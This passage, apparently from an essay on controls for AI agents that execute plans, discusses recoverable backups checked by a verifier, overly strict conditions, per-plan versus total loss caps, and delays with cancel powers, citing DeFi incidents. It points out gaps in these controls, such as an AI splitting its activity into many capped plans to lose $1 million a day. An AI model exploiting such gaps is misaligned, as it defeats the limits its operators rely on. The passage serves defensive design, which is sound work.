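Stopping can also do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so they want a trusted backup to take over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which the verifier checks only that the backup could still recover after the AI's next steps, which is easier than proving that everything the AI does is safe. For a plan that moves customer records, the company could keep the old records as the backup until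 someone has checked the new ones.

The hard part is choosing the conditions. They may leave out the property that matters, as Certora's proofs about Balancer did. Conditions that are too strict block legitimate work, as happened with many of the AI-written contract repairs, and staff may turn the conditions off.

A cap on losses helps even when nobody understands the flaw, as an exposure limit would have at Aave. But capping each plan doesn't cap the total, so an AI that submits 200 plans a day, each with a limit of $5,000, can still lose $1 million a day. The operator also has to limit the total, for example by keeping only enough money for a typical day's payments in the account the AI can use. Legitimate payments will then stop on an unusually busy day. A cap on money also doesn't prevent non-financial harm, such as a plan publishing customers' addresses.

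Delaying irreversible steps gives people time to act. Buterin wrote in a 2016 essay that The DAO's waiting period made the proposed rescue possible. But delays also held up repairs at Compound and Moonwell, and the delay at Tornado Cash gave no protection. Some plans also need to run immediately, such as one that locks a hacked account.

A company can avoid part of this problem by delaying payments but not cancellations. Suppose each refund waits a day, and any of several employees can cancel it immediately. Someone who stole the power to cancel could block every refund but couldn't pay themselves anything. Buterin's 48-hour switch is similar in that the people who hold it can only prevent an action.
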